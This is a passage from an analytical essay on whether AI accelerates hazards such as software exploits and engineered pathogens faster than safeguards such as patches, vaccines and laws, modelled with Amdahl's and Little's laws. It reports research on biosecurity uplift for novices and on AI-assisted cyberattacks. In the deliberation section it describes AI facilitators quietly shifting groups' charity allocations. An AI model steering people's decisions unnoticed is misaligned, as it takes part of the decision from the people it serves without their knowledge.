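The fullest argument that the later steps determine the pace is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, each of which has its own timescale. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan illustrates these stages with a language model, a code editor that uses it, and individuals who use such tools to make simple apps. He stresses the large gap between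 models and products, and adds that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption trails technical capability by decades because institutions, organisations and regulators slow it down. The history Charles Jones describes in *AI and Economic Growth* (2025) offers some support. Electricity and computers took decades to raise output because firms also had to redesign their factories and reorganise their work.

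Their essay is about the adoption of AI, but a new method in biology or weapons engineering also has to become a working product before anyone can use it. Some of the obstacles they describe would not slow an attacker, though. A hospital needs approval, insurance and trained staff before it relies on a new tool, whereas a criminal group needs no licence and may be content with a tool that fails nine times out of ten. The group still faces organisational limits, because it has to recruit people, train them and keep them quiet. But a weapon can be a hazard as soon as one capable group has it, without the adoption by most firms that a technology needs to transform an economy. Slow diffusion is therefore better evidence about when patients will benefit from a discovery than about when somebody could misuse it.

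Kapoor has kept to the thesis. Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026), which announced a podcast with him in January, also compares AI to electricity and the internet. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but objects that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is logically correct, but it does not settle how fast hazards will arrive, which depends on what each kind of attack requires.

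### When one failure is enough

Weak links are why growth accelerates so slowly in Jones and Tonetti's model, but in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones argues that they may still bring risks forward. A good outcome requires every link in a chain to hold, so breaking a single link may be enough to cause a bad one. He gives the example of a malicious user who turns an AI's software engineering skill against the financial system or a virology laboratory.

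The same skill can therefore have a small economic benefit and a large potential for harm. In slides from May 2026, Jones calculates that unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2 per cent richer, because software is about 2 per cent of the economy and everything else would still be scarce. But an attacker who could break into any bank could do serious damage even if the rest of the economy had not sped up.

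Suppose a payments system has twenty equally important parts, all of which have to work. If AI makes one part infinitely productive, Amdahl's formula gives a gain in output of only about 5 per cent. But AI can add much more to the risk of failure. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one fails is 18 per cent. If AI helps attackers raise one part's chance of failing to 20 per cent, the chance that the system fails rises to 34 per cent.

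This depends on the system having no spares. If the bank keeps a backup for the vulnerable part, and attackers have an independent 20 per cent chance of breaking each, they disable both only 4 per cent of the time. Engineers build in redundancy for this reason, but it is harder to arrange for a human population facing a new disease, because each person has only one immune system.

An attack also depends on a chain of steps. Suppose it has five, and a team has a one in five chance of getting through each. The team succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. If AI makes two of the steps certain, the chance rises to one in 125. The other three steps still keep each team's chance low, but the danger to everyone else depends on how many teams try. With a hundred independent teams, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 3 per cent to 55 per cent. Teams that used the same AI would tend to make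 the same mistakes, so the true rise would probably be smaller. Jones similarly considers nuclear weapons manageable because so few people have them.

His argument therefore applies best where an attack takes few steps, many people can attempt it, and a single success does great damage. Software attacks clearly meet the first two conditions. An engineered pathogen that spread from person to person would meet the third, but producing one takes many difficult steps.

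### Software flaws and how soon attackers use them

Software offers the best record of how quickly discoveries reach attackers, because security organisations number and date each flaw they record. By mid-November 2026, they had recorded more than 100,000 that year, more than twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck cited in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). VulnCheck credits AI with helping researchers find most of them. The total doesn't measure hazards, because few of these flaws could cause large-scale harm on their own. Each flaw also existed before it was found, and finding it is the first step towards a repair if the finder tells the software's maker.

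Attackers use about 1.4 per cent of the flaws, a share that has hardly changed. If it holds once attackers have had time to try the newest flaws, doubling the total will double the number in use. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that by the middle of the year attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, a similar 1.3 per cent.

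Counts differ on whether attacks have kept pace with discoveries. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as before, although researchers were publishing far more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January to August, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's growth figure as almost 100 per cent. The two organisations use different definitions, and the growth may also have come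 mostly after June.

Attackers are getting faster. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from the publication of a flaw to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, a speedup of 1.5. Some cases are much quicker. In early 2026 an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups had joined in by the end of the week. Google's researchers suspect that attackers use AI to study fixes and public descriptions of flaws, which is easier than finding new flaws. This fits VulnCheck's finding that the share of exploited flaws already in use by the day of publication fell from 29 to 23 per cent. In such cases, research meant for defence shortens the attackers' work, because a fix shows them what is still wrong on every computer that has not installed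 it.

The evidence changed quickly in the autumn. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible unprecedented rise in attacks because AI could now find long-tolerated flaws at enormous scale. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Attackers had combined automated tools designed for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reconsider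 their risks.

This is much faster than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect for safety-critical uses of AI, probably because the attackers did not have to wait for approval. But the attacks in the NCSC's November account used no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no new abilities. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, but probably not to change what attackers want. So for software, premise 2 holds in the sense that known kinds of attack happen sooner and more often. There is less evidence so far for the sudden, system-wide failure in Jones's example. A thief who breaks into one company usually harms that company and its customers, but a financial collapse would require an attack on many institutions, or on one that the others cannot do without.

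### Biology and the work of the hands

In biology, an attacker has to make something physical. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weak evidence that the models do help, so studies comparing novices with and without AI are more useful.

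AI can help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The laboratory results are very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Only 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group,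 a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

However, the trial does not show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that it had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of them. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If a gain of that size applied at every step of the five-step attack in the earlier example, the whole attack would be 5.4 times as likely to succeed. But no such gain appeared in the number of people who completed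 the trial's full sequence of tasks.

The conditions were easier than a real attacker's in one important respect, because participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and did not have to buy anything, build anything or avoid notice. But the models they used are now well over a year old. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio with colleagues from RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given wrong advice, including on work that needed no laboratory skill, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect.

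Much of the remaining disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also from SecureBio, argue that the term lumps together very different skills. People can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks, but the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. Their argument undermines the idea that inexperience alone keeps the public safe, and is a reason to ask which skills a particular project would need. The paper does not measure how much AI helps with either kind of skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, concludes from the studies so far that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

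Newer models have had little laboratory testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small comparison in which novices planned a hypothetical project using either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese competitor. Nobody tried out the plans, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

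Failure also sets an attacker back further in physical work than in software. Someone attacking a website can try again within minutes, at almost no cost, and AI can make thousands of attempts in parallel. A failed experiment can waste weeks and materials, and each further attempt adds to the risk of discovery. On current evidence, faster research in biology shortens an attacker's planning much more than the rest of the project. But once someone had released a contagious pathogen, the disease would spread without any further work, so even a much lower success rate than in software could be intolerable. Premise 2 is therefore weaker for biology than for software, but being wrong about it would do more harm.

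### Defences have slow steps as well

AI also speeds up the search for defences, and in software the defenders may have the advantage for now. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind the mid-year figures, thinks the most advanced models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before its makers do. In November, Horne said the developers of the Linux operating system had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. A patch needs no clinical trial, but it protects only the computers whose owners install it. People have also been finding flaws faster than they can fix them.

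Medical defences take longer, as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine shows.

| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since the genome was public |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 January | 0 |
| Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design | 13 January | 2 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 65 |
| Final-stage trial begins | 27 July | 198 |
| US regulator authorises emergency use | 18 December | 342 |

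The design took two days out of 342. If AI had reduced that to nothing, the vaccine would have arrived after 340 days, a speedup factor of 1.006. Nearly all of the rest went on manufacturing and trials, and the final trial could not end until enough volunteers had caught the disease to show whether the vaccine worked, which better computers could not have hastened. The two days also understate how much research the vaccine required, because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and knew which part of the virus to target. AI could speed up such groundwork, but the work would have to happen before the outbreak to make a difference.

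An attacker can skip most of the testing that a vaccine needs, such as checking for side effects in 30,000 volunteers. A weapon that works unreliably may still be dangerous, while a vaccine that works unreliably may not get approval. Even if research on both sped up by the same factor, the vaccine would still need a long testing step that the weapon might not.

That long step was not deliberation in the ordinary sense. Moderna applied for authorisation on 30 November, so the regulator's formal review took 18 days, about 5 per cent of the total. If only the time officials spent deciding counts as deliberation, the vaccine is a poor fit for premise 3, that safeguards depend on deliberation. But people had decided earlier how much evidence a vaccine must have, and they could have decided differently. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers might have produced an answer sooner, at some risk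 to their health, and whether to allow that is a question for deliberation, not research.

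## Which parts of lawmaking AI can and cannot speed up

Moderna's vaccine went through an existing approval procedure. A new kind of hazard may need a new law, which usually takes much longer than the regulator's 18-day review. According to premise 3, safeguards depend on deliberation, which AI speeds up much less than research. Passing a law can take months or years, but people deliberate for only part of that time, so whether the premise holds for lawmaking depends on how large that part is.

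A typical law goes through eight stages. Officials draft it, analyse its likely effects and consult the public. Politicians bargain over it, wait for a place on the legislature's agenda, wait out fixed notice periods and vote. Agencies then put it into practice.

AI can speed up drafting, analysis and the sorting of consultation responses, which are mostly work on text and data. Rules set the length of some other stages, such as the public comment period or the minimum gap between two debates, so working faster doesn't shorten them. Bargaining takes as long as people need to understand a proposal, learn what others will accept and check with those they represent. A vote takes little time once a majority agrees. AI can speed up only part of implementation. It might write a manual for inspectors in an hour, but an agency still has to hire the inspectors, and companies need time to comply.

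A bill may wait months for agenda time while the legislature debates the budget, and nobody drafts, analyses or debates it in the meantime. This wait involves neither work that AI could do faster nor deliberation.

### A law that takes 36 months

Suppose a law takes 36 months from the start of drafting to the final vote, with stages that run one after another. The figures are illustrative, and real laws vary widely. Analysing the law's effects, preparing the consultation and working through the responses take six months. The weeks in which the public may respond count as a fixed period. Suppose also that AI makes drafting ten times faster, and analysis and consultation work three times faster.

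| Stage | Months without AI | Months with AI | Months with AI, and bargaining and waiting halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Analysis and consultation | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed periods | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Bargaining and waiting | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Total | 36 | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.23 | 1.77 |

With AI, the law takes 6.7 fewer months. If drafting, analysis and consultation took no time at all, 27 months would remain, so the speedup could not exceed a factor of 1.33. Halving the time for bargaining and waiting would also bring the total down to 27 months, without AI.

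Implementation also adds to the lag. If inspectors need another three years before they can enforce the law, as in the earlier example of a weapons ban, AI reduces the total from 72 months to 65.3 months, a speedup of only 1.10.

The share of the remaining time spent on deliberation depends on the split between bargaining and waiting. If the bill spends 12 of those 18 months waiting for agenda time, bargaining takes up only a fifth of the 29.3 months that the law takes with AI, while waiting takes up 41 per cent and fixed periods 31 per cent. In that case premise 3 is right that AI makes the safeguard arrive only a little sooner, but deliberation is not the main reason.

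Faster drafting could lengthen the wait. If a legislature gets through 20 bills a year and has 20 in the queue, a new bill waits about 12 months. If AI helps ministries submit 24 bills a year instead of 20, the queue grows by four bills and the wait by 2.4 months each year. In less than three years, the longer wait would cancel out the 6.7 months AI saved. Legislators can move an urgent bill to the front of the queue, but the others then wait longer.

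### Drafting rules and sorting comments

According to Schneier's *How AI Will Change Democracy*, in November 2023 Porto Alegre, Brazil, became the first city to enact a law written entirely by AI. A councillor had ChatGPT write a bill about water meters and submitted it without telling his colleagues that AI had written it, and they passed it unchanged. So a model could already write a simple bill in 2023, but this case is weak evidence of how AI would help with a contentious law.

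The US Department of Transportation has a much larger plan, reported by ProPublica in early 2026, to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wants to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, according to Undark (2026). *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) reports that officials apparently believe AI can do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. If AI did 90 per cent of the drafting instantly, drafting would be ten times faster, so the 36-month example already uses the top of that range.

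The 30-day target runs until the draft is ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. That review and the public comment period come afterward. The plan has alarmed some of the department's staff, partly because Zerzan seemed to care more about the number of rules than their quality. "We want good enough," he told a meeting. A poor draft could cause delays longer than the time it saved if reviewers send it back or opponents challenge the finished rule in court.

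The British government's Consult tool grouped more than 50,000 public responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Think Digital Partners (2025) reports that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, and that the government thought manual sorting would have taken weeks. The tool agreed with human analysts 83 per cent of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. Because most of the time went on checking, even an instant tool would save only about two more hours.

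Britain's Department for Transport says it developed and evaluated a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute. Highways Magazine quotes the evaluation's estimate that the tool has saved about 15,000 hours of work, with people spending one to five hours per question reviewing the themes it finds. The estimate assumes that staff would otherwise have analysed every response rigorously by hand, which they might not have done. It also counts hours of labour, so a team of twenty can save hundreds of hours while bringing the decision forward by only a few days.

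Local planning offices are trying the same approach. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot that uses AI to group and summarise residents' and developers' views on local plans, so that officers can spend more time on judgement. In the United States, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that several agencies are developing tools to sort comments, and that the Treasury has a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts regulatory documents.

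*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that rulemaking could be faster without losing the public's contribution if software grouped comments by the issues they raise and the agency recorded how it had dealt with each one. An agency could count thousands of copies of a form letter as a sign of public feeling without treating each as separate evidence. The argument is convincing for common concerns but less so for rare ones, because summaries by language models tend to underrepresent minority views, according to research cited by Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. If one engineer among 50,000 respondents has noticed that a proposed air filter would fail in humid buildings, an officer who reads only the summary may never find out.

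### More comments to process

People also use AI to write to governments. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in submissions to AI. About a quarter involved public participation, requests for information and similar channels, and the rest involved courts and public services. The number of submissions rose in 60 per cent of the cases, and submissions became longer or more complex in 90 per cent. Some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long.

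The collection cannot show how much of each surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues consider the strain on governments moderate so far. Governments responded with AI tools in a quarter of the cases, and in 17 per cent they made submitting harder, for example by blocking addresses or considering a fee. Such barriers work quickly, but they keep out people with little money or few computer skills.

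A Japanese consultation on energy policy drew 41,421 comments, a record for the country's energy plan, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *Cabinet approves 7th Strategic Energy Plan*. Sankei News (2025) reported that just 46 people had sent 3,940 of them, and that the ministry believed they had used AI. The cabinet still approved the plan one day after the government announced the consultation's results, which left outsiders almost no time to respond. A government can keep to its timetable by giving public comments less weight.

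In June 2025, Southern California's regional air quality board voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, which a spokesperson told Canary Media was an unusually high number. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology, found that the comments came from an AI-powered advocacy platform called CiviClick. They may have changed the result, but nobody can say whether they did. Because the vote was close, board members had good reason to want to know how many real residents opposed the rules, and finding that out takes time.

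AI-written comments also differ from human ones in content. *DOCKET* (2026) compared claims in real comments on 558 American rulemakings with claims that a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, generated for the same proposals. Procedural arguments made up 60 per cent of the model's claims but only 16 per cent of the human ones. Most of the model's claims (86 per cent) requested changes to the proposal, and just 5 per cent opposed it outright, compared with 30 per cent of human claims. Fewer than 1 per cent of the model's claims included personal experience. The model had only a basic prompt, so someone who added details of their own work or illness would probably get a more useful comment. Without such details, an agency receives more procedural points to answer and learns little about how a rule would affect anyone.

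Sorting tools help more with repetitive submissions than with distinct ones. They can group 20,000 nearly identical emails in minutes, so an officer needs to read only a few. But 200 long submissions that each raise a different legal objection might take weeks to answer, even with AI. In the 36-month example, if a flood of submissions doubled the work of analysis and consultation, that stage would take four months instead of two, and the overall speedup would fall from 1.23 to 1.15.

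### AI as mediator and delegate

Bargaining is a harder test of whether AI can speed up lawmaking. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, which tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in Britain. Participants, usually in groups of five, each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model generated statements that the group might support, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system ran a simulated election on these predictions to choose which statements to show. The members ranked those statements and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to produce revised statements for another vote.

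In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and could win a bonus for writing a better statement than the machine. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result does not show that the system would beat an experienced diplomat.

Groups that used the machine also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no change. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the British population, opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions but did not shift on Brexit.

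The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes, but a round of deliberation still lasted about 15 minutes because people had to read, think and write. If a human mediator took five minutes to write each of the two statements, the round would last about 25 minutes. Replacing the mediator with the machine would therefore make the round only about 1.7 times faster.

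The participants also had nothing to lose by endorsing a paragraph about prisons, whereas a farmer who accepts a costly rule on livestock diseases gives up income, and a government that accepts weapons inspections gives up secrecy. The experiment is good evidence that AI can find wording that people with different opinions will accept, but it did not test whether AI can settle a conflict of interests.

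AI may be better at bringing more people into a deliberation than at shortening it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would look for agreement at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. With one 15-minute round at each level, this would take 45 minutes. A fourth level would raise the number of participants to 10,000 and add another 15 minutes. Nobody has yet shown that this would produce more than a bland statement that few people could object to.

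A later trial, in which the choices had real consequences, was less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss in groups of three how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. Each group held three live chats. In the first study, a different AI model facilitated each chat. In the second, one chat had no facilitator and the other two had AI facilitators that used different strategies. The facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because they felt it included everyone, although it did not make their contributions more equal.

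Parisi and colleagues used general-purpose models that are now outdated, whereas the Habermas Machine was trained specifically to find common ground. They also fixed each discussion at five minutes, so the trial could not show whether AI would shorten a long negotiation. The shift in the money is the more important finding for lawmaking, because a facilitator that moved a compulsory safety budget by five points without anyone noticing would have made part of the decision itself.

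People could save far more time by sending an AI to deliberate for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental website where each user's AI agent interviews them and then joins debates on their behalf. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.75) than those they wrote after interviewing their users on the topic (0.65). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that the agents were partly giving the language model's usual answer instead of their users' views. The interviews helped, but they took up users' time, which the agents were supposed to save.

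AI can also help people follow a debate they did not attend. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested a tool that summarises what residents have said at council meetings, with links to the original comments. Among 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who felt local government heard their own voice rose from 28 to 46 per cent, but their belief that public comments influence the council hardly changed.

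### Whether slowness is a defect

Some writers think government is too slow and that AI could help fix this. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist, says that societies took about two centuries to work through the upheavals that followed the printing press, and argues that they probably do not have that long this time. The essay calls American government "ossified" and warns that AI would lose its advantages of speed and scale if a person had to approve every decision. It proposes keeping human approval for the most important choices and relaxing it elsewhere.

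The strongest argument on this side is that people suffer while others deliberate. American doctors, patients and donor families redesigned the rules for allocating donated kidneys, which took 20 years according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues and about a decade according to other accounts. Patients and doctors widely praised the new rules, but everyone who needed a kidney in the meantime had to rely on the old ones, which the participants had come to think unfair.

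Enríquez and colleagues, by contrast, argue that deliberation is inherently slow. People need time to understand one another's views and change their minds, and hurrying them removes the benefit. They are also more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. On this view, the time is part of what deliberation produces, just as the 45 minutes are part of a performance of Schubert's quartet, so AI should make information easier to get but leave people time to think.

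The kidney rules also support this argument. The participants disagreed about what was fair, and they kept meeting until most of them could accept a compromise that fully satisfied hardly anyone. A language model could have written the final formula in an afternoon, but the patients would have had little reason to accept it. The two sides disagree about how many of the years spent on the rules were necessary, and one case cannot settle the question because nobody can rerun the process in half the time.

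Removing people from lawmaking does not guarantee speed either. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents with different goals had to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from fewer than 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they achieved almost nothing of substance. Better design might fix this, but the result suggests that some of the delay comes from reconciling different goals, whether people or AI agents do it.

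Slow procedures also give people time to find mistakes, but AI weakens this argument for slowness. Imagine a bill with ten serious mistakes, and reviewers who find a fifth of the remaining ones each month. After three months about five mistakes are left, and after nine months about one. If AI made the reviewers three times as fast, they would get down to one in three months. This works for contradictions and loopholes that a reader can find in the text, but less well for problems that only outsiders know about. A nurse may know that a proposed filter is too noisy for a ward at night, but she has to hear about the bill and find time to respond. AI-written comments seldom contain such experience.

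Legitimacy is harder to judge, because people can feel included without having influence. In the charity trial, participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI facilitators steered the money. A government that measured legitimacy only with satisfaction surveys might therefore approve a fast procedure that gave people less control. It would also need to check whether people's arguments had changed the decision.

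Neither side has much reason to defend the months a bill spends in a queue. Removing the 12 months of waiting from the 36-month law, on top of the gains from AI, would cut the total time to 17.3 months, a speedup of 2.08. The politicians would still have their six months of bargaining and the public its full comment period. Some waiting may be useful if it lets tempers cool or gives opponents time to organise, but a legislature that wanted those benefits could set a deliberate waiting period of whatever length it needed.

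## What the models predict for the gap between hazards and safeguards

AI shortens the lag by cutting the time for the 36-month law to 29.3 months. The backlog also depends on how often hazards arrive, and faster research may bring them more often. Amdahl's law gives the speedup of each process, and a rule from queueing theory converts the two speedups into a change in the backlog. Nobody knows how often hazards arrive, so the prediction is an illustration with assumed numbers.

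### Little's law

John Little, an American operations researcher, proved in 1961 a rule that holds for shops, hospitals and any other system that things enter and later leave. The average number inside equals the number that enter per year multiplied by the average time each one stays. For hazards, this means

backlog = arrivals per year × lag

Suppose a new hazard arrives every two years, or 0.5 a year, and each takes six years to bring under control. The backlog, meaning the average number of hazards open at once, is then 0.5 × 6, or 3. Over a century, 50 hazards would each stay open for six years, which is 300 years in total, or an average of three open at any time over the 100 years. If arrivals rise fivefold to 2.5 a year and the lag stays at six years, the backlog rises to 15.

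The rule holds even when arrivals are irregular and lags differ, as long as the averages stay steady for long enough. After a sudden change, the backlog takes time to reach its new level. If arrivals jumped to 2.5 a year today, people would still be closing old hazards at 0.5 a year, so the backlog would grow by two a year for six years before settling at 15.

Little's law also applies to each stage of the lag. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) divides the lag in governing workplace robots into the time it takes to notice their effects, the time institutions take to respond and the time before help reaches the people affected. Suppose the six-year lag consists of one year to notice a hazard, three to agree on a law and two to put it into force. Of the three open hazards, on average 0.5 are unnoticed, 1.5 are under negotiation and one is awaiting enforcement.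 With five times the arrivals, 2.5 of the 15 open hazards would be unnoticed, so an official count would include only 12.5. Liu similarly warns that a government may respond quickly to the robots it can see and still lag badly if companies report only a small share of them.

### When both processes speed up

Suppose 40 per cent of the six-year lag does not speed up, the same share as in the six-plus-four-year example. If research becomes ten times faster, the lag falls to 2.76 years.

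To work out arrivals, assume that people keep the same number of dangerous projects in progress and start a new one whenever one finishes. If each project takes a third of the time, three times as many hazards arrive per year. The backlog therefore changes by the hazard speedup divided by the safeguard speedup. If h is the unaccelerated share for hazards, g is the share for safeguards and research becomes s times faster, Amdahl's formula gives

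backlog multiplier = (g + (1 − g)/s) / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the multiplier approaches g/h.

The table compares laboratory hazards, which have an unaccelerated share of 20 per cent, with software hazards, which have a share of 2 per cent. The 20 per cent figure may be too low, given how little AI helped novices in the laboratory.

| Research speedup | Lag (years) | Backlog of laboratory hazards | Backlog of software hazards |
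|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 2.44 | 5.9 | 40.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.4 | 6 | 60 |

At a tenfold research speedup, the backlog multiplies by 1.64 for laboratory hazards and 3.9 for software hazards. However fast research becomes, the backlog can multiply by at most 2 for laboratory hazards and 20 for software hazards. At a twofold speedup, which is close to the current one for AI research, it grows by 17 per cent for laboratory hazards and 37 per cent for software hazards.

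The lag falls in every row while the backlog rises, so the numbered argument's conclusion that the gap widens is right about the backlog but wrong about the lag. The world would take less time to deal with a particular pathogen, but an official responsible for all the open hazards would have more of them to handle.

The largest figures in the table are the least reliable because they depend on a very small unaccelerated share, which nobody has measured for any real hazard. Raising that share from 2 to 4 per cent for software hazards would halve the maximum backlog from 60 to 30. If the hazard has a larger unaccelerated share than the safeguard, faster research shrinks the backlog. The weapon that needs three years of research and five of testing, building and training has an unaccelerated share of 62.5 per cent, so tenfold faster research would reduce a backlog of such weapons from 3 to 2.1.

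The assumption about projects matters as much as the shares. Suppose people start dangerous projects no more often than before, perhaps because few have a reason to. If a laboratory project used to take ten years, five are in progress when research speeds up. Those five now finish within about 2.8 years, and then hazards again arrive at 0.5 a year. The backlog would eventually settle at 1.4, less than half its old level. But cheaper research might attract more people. If they doubled the number of projects in progress, the backlog of laboratory hazards would reach 9.9 instead of 4.9.

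### When decisions have to queue

So far each safeguard has taken the same time however many others were under way. But a committee can decide only so many things a year. Suppose every safeguard has to go through a single committee, which handles one at a time and takes four months over each on average, so it can settle three a year. In the simplest model of a queue, where arrivals and decision times vary at random,

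mean time = 1 / (decisions per year − arrivals per year)

When safeguards reach the committee at a rate of 0.5 a year, each spends an average of 0.4 years there, including less than a month of waiting. The average rises to two years at 2.5 arrivals a year and to ten years at 2.9. At three arrivals a year, the queue has no stable average length and the average time grows without limit.

At 2.5 arrivals a year, the average delay is two years even though the committee is idle for a sixth of the time. This happens because hazards sometimes arrive close together, and the committee can't use its idle months to work on them in advance. By Little's law, 2.5 arrivals a year and an average delay of two years mean that the committee has five safeguards to finish on average. A new safeguard therefore waits about twenty months for those five and then takes four months itself. As arrivals approach three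 a year, the committee has hardly any idle time left to clear a backlog.

A real committee can do better by planning its agenda. If hazards arrived at even intervals and each decision took exactly four months, no hazard would have to wait unless more than three arrived a year.

Laboratory hazards can never arrive faster than 2.5 a year, however fast research becomes, because the slow steps in producing them limit the rate. The committee can always keep up, but only narrowly. If the original lag included 0.4 years with the committee, the lag with unlimited research speed is 4 years instead of 2.4, and the backlog is 10 hazards instead of 6.

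Once research is about 6.7 times faster, software hazards arrive more quickly than the same committee can settle them. At a tenfold speedup, 4.2 arrive each year and the committee settles three, so the backlog grows by about 1.2 a year for as long as these rates hold. The table's figure of 11.7 would then be far too low. Before AI, the committee was idle five sixths of the time, so even a long record of settling hazards promptly would not have revealed the problem.

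### Papers and patches

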